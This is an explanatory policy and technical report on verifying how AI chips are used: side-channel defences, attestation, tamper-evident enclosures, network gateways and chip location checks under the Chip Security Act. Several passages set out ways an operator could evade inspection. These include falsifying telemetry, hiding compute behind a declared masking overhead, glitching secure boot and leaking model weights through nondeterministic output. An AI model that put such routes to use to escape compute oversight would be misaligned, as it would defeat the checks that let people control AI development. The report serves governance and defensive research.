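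Ding and colleagues cite earlier studies in which masking increased a neural network's clock cycles by 127% and shuffling increased running time by 18%. Kurian and colleagues explain that neither method suits existing TPUs. Masking would require hardware changes, and the published shuffling methods assume that a chip performs operations one at a time, whereas GPUs and TPUs perform many at once.

#### Skipping operations

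Ding and colleagues developed a lower-overhead defence for image networks. Their software skips the multiplications for randomly chosen pixels, which removes part of the signal and shifts the rest in time. If it skips half the pixels, an attacker needs about 4ʲ times as many recordings to recover the j-th weight in a sequence, which is four times as many for the first weight and 1,024 times as many for the fifth.

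In tests on three networks, with 70% of the pixels kept, the defence added 0.3–2.2% to the computation time and reduced accuracy by 1.7–5.7% of its original value. Accuracy fell less when the software always kept the most important pixels.

The defence protects only the first layer, because an attacker normally needs that layer's results to attack the next one. The first few weights remain exposed, and a more capable attacker might combine signals from several moments. The experiments used a microcontroller. A language model might also cope less well with missing input than an image network.

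#### Several versions of each layer

The defence by Kurian and colleagues works on existing Edge TPUs. The developer trains several versions of each layer, with different weights but nearly the same function, and the device picks one version of each layer at random for each input. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 possible combinations.

The overhead was much higher than for skipping operations. Depending on the network and the number of versions, inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, the model was 1.04 to 4.3 times as large, and training took 1.9 to 30 times as long. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Protecting only the first two layers of an EfficientNet image network still raised its running time from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds. The Edge TPU cannot switch between versions at run time, so for some layers it computes all of them and multiplies the unwanted results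 by zero. More flexible chips could avoid this.

The researchers measured the protection by comparing recordings of a fixed input with recordings of random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as evidence that the signal depends on the data. In a small two-layer network, using two versions of each layer reduced the second layer's highest score from 312 to 101. The first layer's highest score fell only from 155 to 152, because the defence does not hide the inputs.

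The defence makes an attack harder but does not remove the leak. With eight very different versions, most of the second layer scored below 4.5, but this test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so a score of 4.5 in the smaller test would be about 10 in the larger one.

### What the defences would do to an inspection

Shielding is the easiest defence to combine with inspection. A shielded chip still draws current through a cable, so a power meter outside the enclosure keeps working. Filters on the cable could stop the meter from detecting fast changes in current but would barely affect its measurement of total energy. An electromagnetic sensor would have to go inside the shield.

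The other defences change the computation itself, and the studies of workload classification did not test them. Their probable effects follow from how they work:

| Defence | What should still work | What could become less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Metering total energy | Compute accounting that ignores the extra operations |
| Shuffling within a layer | Metering energy, recognizing training | Comparison with very fast reference recordings |
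| Skipping operations | Metering energy, recognizing training | Exact repetition of declared work |
| Several versions of each layer | Metering total energy | Exact repetition, compute accounting, checks of the architecture |

Training should remain recognizable under shuffling because its pattern lasts from milliseconds to seconds, while shuffling moves individual operations by much less time. Masking and multiple versions would change the length of each step, so a classifier might need new examples. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest another defence, switching at random between smaller variants of a model. This is meant to hide the model's architecture, so it would undermine a check that the architecture matches the declared one.

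Energy use is harder to disguise because, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, every operation uses energy. But an operator could attribute higher energy use to a defence that adds operations. If masking takes 127% more cycles, an operator that declared it but did not use it could do the declared work in 44% of the expected time and use the other 56% for something else. The inspector would have to confirm that the defence was running, which might require access to the software.

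Random choices also make it harder to check a declared job by repeating part of it and comparing the results. The operator could save the random numbers and give them to the trusted cluster, which could then repeat the calculation exactly. The saved numbers would need the same protection as the weights, since an attacker who had them could undo much of the defence.

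## Hardware that would make the readings trustworthy

An operator with its own data centre controls the software that its telemetry passes through, so it may be able to falsify the readings. In a grant proposal on the website Manifund, Rahman writes that weaknesses in NVIDIA's software, and in any operating system running beside the workload, could let an operator insert readings that make training look like inference. Engineers have proposed several kinds of hardware to prevent this. Most exist only as designs, and chip makers did not build their current security features to withstand an owner with physical access.

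### What a trustworthy reading requires

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits its use. Rahman and Tajdari list three things it must guarantee before an inspector can rely on their classifier at an operator's own site:

- **A protected path from the counter.** The monitoring program must get its readings from a source the operator cannot alter, such as a secure area within the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip.
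- **Signed transmission.** The hardware must sign the readings with a secret key, so that nobody can change them on the way. Each message must also contain a fresh random number, or the operator could record the telemetry of an honest job and send it again later.
- **Verified monitoring software.** The inspector must be able to confirm that the operator has not replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

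Signing is not enough without the other two. A signature shows which chip a message came from, but a chip with altered firmware can still sign a false reading.

### Secure boot and attestation

Many chips already use secure boot, which checks the firmware every time the chip starts. The manufacturer signs approved firmware with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. If someone has changed the firmware, the check fails and the chip does not run it. Some chips also reject old firmware versions, which may have known flaws.

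Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about its identity or the software it is running. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses keys into each H100 during manufacture. The chip signs a report on its firmware, and a protected area of the host's processor checks the report. In principle, NVIDIA could add a monitoring program to the firmware, and the chip could then send signed telemetry that the operator's software could not alter. This would require no new hardware, but it would require NVIDIA's cooperation, because the chip accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the approval of firmware to an inspector.

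People with physical access to a chip can sometimes bypass secure boot by disturbing the chip's power supply during the signature check. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that chips can repeat important steps to detect such interference. Baker and colleagues argue that, for oversight, secure boot must at least leave evidence when someone defeats it or switches it off.

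### Confidential computing

Confidential computing goes further by isolating a program and its data in a protected area that even the operating system cannot read. Two parties could use it to run a test without showing each other their secrets. The operator supplies an encrypted model, the inspector supplies encrypted test questions, and both approve the program that will run the test. The hardware then runs the program and signs the result. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

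The same technology can produce a record of how a developer trained a model. Petrie and Aarne describe systems from two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use keys in the hardware to sign a list of the software and data loaded for training. An auditor with the full logs can then check that the training happened as the developer described. But the developer could also run unrecorded jobs outside the protected area, and the inspector would still need compute accounting to find those.

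Physical access is a more serious problem for oversight. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all exclude physical attacks from the threats their protected areas are meant to resist. Earlier attacks worked only on processors with older DDR4 memory, but one called TEE.fail also worked with DDR5, which the newest systems use. The exclusion makes some sense in the usual commercial setting, where a company rents computers and wants to protect its data from other software on them. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft US government report on confidential computing, also deals with cloud workloads. In a treaty inspection, however, the party under suspicion has the chips in its own building and could attack them physically.

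Software attacks are also common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in confidential computing and related security technologies from Intel and AMD. Manufacturers can repair some flaws with new firmware, but not those in the circuits. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Scale was another limit. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, NVIDIA's early-access version worked only within a single server, while frontier training runs use thousands of chips in many servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic about protecting a model's weights and considers it achievable on current hardware, but it too finds that most chips do not yet have complete governance functions.

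### Meters on the chip

Attestation can identify the software on a chip, but enforcing a compute threshold also requires counting or limiting the chip's computation. Chip designers could do this most cheaply by adapting existing counters. Ansari cites a RAND report that lists counters on the H100 for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. New circuits could compare these counts with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest approach against a dishonest operator, because firmware can access the counters and NVIDIA designed them for debugging. It might be adequate for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud providers.

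James Petrie has proposed a more secure design, which Ansari describes in detail. It spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling logic that the chip needs to work. A block first generates a random number. The licensing authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key permanently built into its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block receives a usage allowance, which falls as the chip computes. When the allowance reaches zero, the block disables the logic it controls and the chip stops working properly.

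Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 0.5% of them. An attacker would have to attack many blocks instead of one, but the blocks would be spread across the chip with no single barrier to protect them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against side channels and physical interference. The blocks could be larger, since tripling their size would still use only 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

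This design does more to limit computation than to measure it. A regulator would know roughly the most computation a chip could have done from the allowance it had granted, but not whether the chip had used that allowance for training or inference.

### A separate processor for checking the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the checking to a second, simpler chip. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the accelerator and check that its work followed agreed rules, and a sealed enclosure would protect both chips from tampering. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea, and Petrie and Aarne's later report for ARIA, a British government research agency, developed the engineering.

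In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor or a buffer that the processor can read, so the inspector does not have to trust the accelerator's own reports. The guarantee processors on many accelerators could together count the FLOP in a training run and sign a certificate that the total was below a limit. The operator could show the inspector this certificate without revealing the model.

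The guarantee processor could also repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations to check them. A Blackwell chip has 192 cores, so a guarantee processor that could keep up with one core would need about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

To stop anyone from reading or changing data between enclosures, the guarantee processors would encrypt it. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost for an H100 as a share of the chip's computing power:

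| Data to encrypt | Maximum traffic per second | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic to the host and the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| Traffic to neighbouring chips over NVLink | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
| Traffic to the chip's main memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

An enclosure around a whole server would therefore be cheaper to run than one around each processor, because only the traffic in the first row would leave it.

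Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security but would take years and need the manufacturer's help. A quicker option is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already uses its own network cards in NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs. A replacement card could monitor traffic between servers but not the much larger flow between neighbouring chips. It could also be set up to read the accelerators' memory, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might be able to falsify what an added device reads.

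### Sealed enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it, as a broken seal does. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the interference as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing secret keys or permanently disabling the accelerator. It needs sensors that are always on and a battery in case someone cuts the power.

One common sensor is a fine wire mesh in the enclosure's wall, whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) instead describes a system that sends a radio signal through the inside of a computer's case, compares the result with a stored reference and raises an alarm if they differ too much. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) points out that a determined attacker might build a copy of the case to learn how the alarm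 behaves, which the original work had not considered. Petrie and Aarne add that tests of a radio-based prototype had used only metal probes.

Some companies already sell tamper-responsive enclosures for smaller chips that hold cryptographic keys. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, made by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's security standard. Nobody had publicly broken these models, though researchers had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat even the best enclosures. A start-up called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. According to a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong, TamperSec's enclosures prevent even changes of a few nanometres to a chip, but the notice gives no test results.

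AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for a B200. The enclosure must let air or liquid through without giving an attacker a way in.

Accelerators break down too often for an operator to seal a rack and leave it closed for years. Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model, had one unexpected interruption about every 50,000 GPU-hours, a rate that Cankaya and colleagues use to estimate hardware failures in general. At that rate, an enclosure with eight GPUs would have a failure about every 260 days, and one with 72 GPUs about every 29 days, though not every failure would require a repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators, which is easier in some network layouts than in others. Without spares, inspectors would have to supervise repairs and reseal the enclosure.

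### Sensors and network taps

External sensors avoid many of these problems because an operator cannot change their readings through software, but they need their own seals, cameras or inspections. Rahman's funding proposal is for a test rig with six consumer GPUs, a thermal camera, microphones, and temperature and magnetic sensors.

The number of sensors depends on how much error the inspector can accept. Baker and colleagues think that small error margins might require one for every accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise.

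Network taps record data travelling between computers. Baker and colleagues propose recording a random sample of the data that accelerators exchange, then checking whether it fits the declared workload. The most informative taps would be on the links between individual accelerators, but the equipment for those links is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign it. Taps further away are easier to add but miss much of the communication. If the data is encrypted, the inspector also needs the key.

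The gateway in the June 2026 proposal by Cankaya and colleagues hashes only the data that enters or leaves the cluster, so the proposal avoids the links inside it. If 0.1% of the operator's stored records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

The gateway also makes it harder to smuggle out information in ways the hashes would not reveal. Some fields in network messages can hold arbitrary values and so could carry hidden data, so the gateway overwrites them. Where the new values must be random, the operator and the inspector each commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

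The largest remaining leak is in the text that AI models produce. Running a model twice can give slightly different results, so an inspector who repeats a job has to allow small differences, and an operator could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produced 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is a worst case, and software that gives exactly the same result every time could prevent most of this leakage.

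If all other connections were blocked, a perfect gateway would make a hidden model hard to take out of the building, but it would not prevent an operator from training one. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design on hardware. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans network messages at that speed.

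### Six layers of verification

All of these devices can fail, so Baker and colleagues recommend combining them with evidence from people. They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the others:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that are difficult to repair |
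| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power draw and other physical signals | Limited precision and unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know of a violation, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between staff accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
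| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

FlexHEG is classed with the network taps because its processor examines data on its way to and from the accelerator. Chip features give the most direct view of a computation. Taps and sensors give a less complete view, but an inspector can get some of them from a supplier it trusts and add them to existing chips.

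The inspector has to check that declared work is what the operator says it is and that no undeclared work is taking place, at known sites or elsewhere. A violator will exploit whichever check is weakest, so excellent sensors in declared data centres are of little use if the operator can easily build a secret one.

Evidence from staff can make the technical layers harder to defeat. An operator that wanted to alter thousands of chips would need engineers to find a weakness and technicians to exploit it, and any of them might talk. Published contributor lists have 287 names for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers could fall as AI takes over more of the work.

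### How close the hardware is to use

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear in more than one category because a simple version is ready and a stronger one is not:

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, facility power monitoring, on-site inspection, workload classification with cooperative operators |
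| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Commercial attestation, chip registries, workload classification that resists evasion |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, attestation that resists states, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, networking limits built into chips |

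The mechanisms a treaty would need most are mainly in the third category. One exception is on-site inspection, which is available now but takes a lot of work and cannot monitor chips continuously. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) notes that enforcement proposals in particular are still mostly policy ideas that engineers could not yet build.

FlexHEG has progressed a little further than its rating suggests. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues described work on a proof of concept made from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor accounting for most of the cost. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By April 2025, a prototype was using detailed power measurements. This work is still far from producing a guarantee processor that can keep up with a data-centre accelerator inside a secure enclosure.

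Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become widespread. If development had started when Ansari's paper appeared, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

Petrie and Aarne use a different method and reach a similar range, 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones in frontier development. They aimed to have FlexHEG ready by 2027, a goal that only devices added to existing chips could plausibly have met.

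Delay could also make the hardware harder to introduce. Governments can influence chip designs today partly because few companies make advanced chips. Ansari expects this influence to weaken if other countries, especially China, develop their own production, which could happen before the mechanisms are widespread.

### New weaknesses and hidden functions

A guarantee processor would be a new target for attackers, and its designer could hide functions in it, just as functions could be hidden in an inspector's sensors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. Publishing a design helps outsiders look for such weaknesses, but the weaknesses can be subtle, and a physical enclosure is harder to check than software.

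Rival groups of countries could design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each group could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different answers. A secret function in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. The groups could also put one enclosure inside another. As an example, Aarne and Petrie write that this redundancy might increase overhead from 5% to 10%.

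This arrangement would protect against false results, but it would also let either side lock the other's accelerators by making its own processor give wrong answers.

### Off-switches and the concentration of power

A mechanism that can enforce a licence can also disable a chip. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence had expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Whoever issued the licences could use this power in a trade dispute or a war. The United States has the most influence over advanced chips, so other countries have reason to object. The International Atomic Energy Agency, often cited as a model, cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely.

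Petrie and colleagues would require several parties to sign each change to the rules. They also suggest that chips should need an update about every three months, so that none could continue under old rules. But if an update needed five signatures out of seven, any three parties could block it by refusing to sign, and the chips would stop working. The proposed remedy is to let every chip return to a permanent set of minimal rules, such as a limit on cluster size. This would also protect owners from increasingly restrictive updates.

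Baker and colleagues suggest separating inspection from enforcement. The operator would issue its own licences from a small number of known chips, and the inspector would monitor those chips' communications. The inspector would learn how many accelerators had licences but could not withhold a licence. An agreement that only needs verification could leave out the off-switch.

The risk extends beyond foreign governments. Ansari notes that large AI companies could influence the rules to keep out competitors, and that an authoritarian government could use a chip registry against its own researchers. Baker and colleagues would limit oversight to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies. But policymakers could lower that threshold later.

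The hardware must also be cheap enough for developers to accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from political leaders. On these figures, encrypting traffic over NVLink would be too expensive for a voluntary scheme.

### Why evidence of tampering may be enough

No known enclosure would keep out a capable state indefinitely. Ansari argues for accepting evidence of tampering instead, because opponents differ in what they can do. A company trying to avoid a reporting rule would mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and secure boot can address. Well-funded criminals could physically attack selected chips. A state could edit a chip's circuits in a specialized laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one would be extremely expensive.

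A large training run needs many chips, so the inspector does not have to detect every altered one. Suppose an operator has secretly tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, enough to reach the EU threshold in about 290 days. Examining 300 chips chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. If the operator tampered with 10,000 chips to reach the threshold in a month, examining 30 would give about the same chance.

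These figures assume that the inspector always recognizes tampering. If the inspector missed it in half the altered chips examined, the chance of catching the operator with 1,000 altered chips would fall from 95% to 78%, and the inspector would have to examine about 600 chips to bring it back to 95%. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, and recommend combining several kinds of seal with cameras.

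Sampling also offers little protection if the manufacturer has built a secret function into every chip, because the altered chips would all look the same. Ansari considers this the most serious threat from a state. The inspector would need to compare chips with a trusted design or monitor the factory.

Tamper evidence works only while inspections continue. An operator could expel the inspectors, break the seals openly and start a prohibited training run. Other countries would know, but the chips would still work. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how an operator has used its chips, but not for guaranteeing how it will use them in future. For that, they propose enclosures that permanently disable the accelerator when someone breaks in. A false alarm could destroy a working chip. If false alarms destroyed one chip in 1,000 each year, an operator with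 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would lose about $3 million of hardware a year.

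## Chip monitoring in law and industry

By early December 2026, governments and chip makers had made much more progress on checking where AI chips are than on checking what they run. The US Congress was close to requiring checks on exported chips, and NVIDIA had told some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips were. No rule in force in the EU or the United States appears to require anyone to measure a chip's workload.

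US export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang said NVIDIA itself had complied with the controls. A location check could help find smuggled chips.

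A location check would not help with another problem that senators raised. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, citing reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Those chips may be where their owners declared them to be, so they would pass the check whatever they were running.

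### How location verification works

The leading method measures how quickly a chip answers a message, or ping. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. The landmark then checks the signature and records how long the round trip took.

The round-trip time limits the distance, as in Alpay and Alpay's network timings. At about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, the greatest possible distance is:

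d = 200 km × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 10 ms, the chip is within about 1,000 km. For a landmark in Singapore, that rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, so a chip there could not reply through fibre in less than 20 ms. Radio and laser signals through air or space are faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond, but the chip would still have to be within 1,500 km to reply in 10 ms.

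The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and signing takes time. If signing took 4 ms of the 10, the chip would be within 600 km. However, the inspector can subtract those 4 ms only if it is certain that the chip can't sign faster. More landmarks narrow down the location. If a server in Bangkok, about 1,400 km from Singapore, also gets a reply within 10 ms, the chip must be where the two circles overlap.

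Network delays that hardly matter in Singapore can matter near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.3 ms to show that the chip is not in China. Ordinary network delays could make a chip in Hanoi miss that limit. Repeating the test and using the fastest reply can reduce this problem.

The signature stops a smuggler from leaving an ordinary computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in China. The computer would have to forward each random number to the real chip and wait for the signature, which would add at least 20 ms. But this protection depends on the key staying inside the chip, so location verification has the same weakness against physical attacks as other forms of attestation.

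The basic measurement works on current hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions demonstrations on NVIDIA's H100. *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (The Standard, December 2025) describes a version that NVIDIA had shown privately. It used signal delays and the chips' confidential computing features to indicate which country a chip was in.

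### What location checks would add to enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has such limited resources that cracking down on smuggling has been almost impossible. Investigators have to follow chips through many companies and countries.

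*Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, assesses whether location verification would help. It compares methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concludes that pings and physical inspections are the most feasible. It finds pings more robust than inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail in chips for examination. It also finds them cheaper than physical inspections and easier to extend as the number of chips grows.

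The researchers recommend using pings to produce leads and inspectors to follow them up. They expect a national system to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It would show BIS where to look and make smuggling more expensive. But they also find significant shortcomings in it, which they think have received too little attention in the debate.

A chip that stops responding is hard to interpret, because it may have been smuggled, have failed or have been switched off by its owner. Suppose 1% of a million exported chips are unresponsive at any time for legitimate reasons. BIS would have 10,000 chips to explain in addition to any smuggled ones, and could not visit them all. It would do better to look for unusual groups, such as a whole shipment that stopped responding in the same week.

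Chips can also change hands several times. CSET therefore recommends that a single body know where each chip is meant to be and report any that are elsewhere. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. A third party certified by BIS should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose their own methods, and BIS could require the best ones after a test period.

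Location checks work only on chips that contain the mechanism, and a company that has chips made to its own design can leave it out. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to buy more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms". The bill's requirements have since become looser.

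The Senate version of the Chip Security Act would have required built-in location verification within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's summary. It would have applied to chips in the export-control categories for high-performance AI hardware. According to CSIS, exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

A House committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Within a year of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted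 the chip, but only as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the law takes effect.

The committee's definition of the mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and one of its examples is a periodic audit or inventory at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, so it could comply with the law by sending people to count chips, without requiring any chip to respond to an electronic check.

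Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits could be announced in advance. An owner who knows the date can remove incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive, which is why nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, given how fast AI is developing, and assumes that pressure from industry lengthened them.

#### Off-switches and trade

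Some opponents fear that the bill would lead to remote off-switches. CAIS Action Fund, a supporter, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from interpreting the law as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which stops a chip working outside an approved area). A company could still add one voluntarily.

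Supporters also argue that location checks could make trade easier. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) includes a finding that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. That benefit depends on the government relaxing other restrictions.

#### Status in December 2026

In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Congressional leaders had agreed to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December, shortly before the hearing with Huang, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress expected to release the text within days.

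The same package included two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and also addresses remote access to chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. Senator Elizabeth Warren supported all three bills and wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

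If the final text keeps the House committee's timetable and becomes law in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. The requirement might not cover chips that had already left the United States, depending on whether their owners re-exported or transferred them.

### Whether chip makers can comply

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025, when Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill on chip tracking, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them.

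Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, gave a different account in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, summarized in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster said that NVIDIA representatives who worked with him on technical questions had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. A second summary, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), describes pings as tougher than the bill's other options, facility inspections and company statements.

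Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and the account relies on memory. But the account is consistent with the demonstrations on H100s and with NVIDIA's own work on location software. The association's objection is stronger if it concerns scale, because nobody has publicly shown a system that can check millions of chips belonging to many owners, some of whom are trying to defeat it. The objection is weaker against the bill as a whole, because auditors can already visit a data centre and read serial numbers.

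### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA announced a monitoring service for data-centre operators in December 2025 and later released it as Fleet Intelligence. The service is free, and NVIDIA described it as optional and as a way to keep chips healthy and in use. Operators install a program, called an agent, on their host computers, and it sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud. NVIDIA publishes the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects, and says the agent cannot change the host's configuration.

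The agent collects much more than a location check needs. The table gives examples from NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale*, with the possible use to an inspector alongside NVIDIA's reason for collecting each reading:

| Data | NVIDIA's reason | Possible use to an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of each GPU | Warranty and inventory | Identifying the chip |
| Public internet address | Auditing and tracing outside access | A rough indication of location |
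| Power and total energy | Billing and energy accounting | Estimating the amount of computation |
| Activity of the tensor cores | Tuning AI programs | Estimating the amount of computation |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Finding imbalances in multi-GPU jobs | Recognizing jobs that use several chips |
| Clock speeds and temperature | Finding chips that have slowed down | Interpreting the power readings |

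The full list includes all nine signals that Rahman and Tajdari used to recognize training, and the NVLink traffic their classifier lacked. It also includes tensor-core activity and clock speed, the two readings in the formula for Overall FLOP Utilization. Separate readings for integer, half-precision and double-precision work on the tensor cores would help identify the number format, which the formula does not determine. NVIDIA would therefore have much of the data it needs to estimate what its customers' chips are doing, depending on how often the agent takes readings. Its pages describe health checks and usage reports, but no attempt to distinguish training from inference.

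The readings might also be unreliable if an operator wanted to mislead NVIDIA. NVIDIA uses attestation to check the configuration of each supported chip once a day or on demand. It describes signatures for this check but not for the telemetry, which passes through an agent on a computer that the operator controls. The service supports attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it can monitor older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but cannot verify their integrity this way.

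#### From optional to compulsory

NVIDIA's location-tracking software for AI GPUs does little against smugglers because installing it is optional. Tom's Hardware made this point in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* when NVIDIA announced the software.

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, NVIDIA said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool will verify the identity and location of NVIDIA's products so that BIS can audit them.

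This is a condition that a supplier sets for some of its customers, not a legal requirement. It does not cover other kinds of buyer or anyone who obtains chips on the black market. NVIDIA would also be checking companies whose business it wants to keep. This sort of conflict of interest led CSET to recommend an independent operator for the servers.

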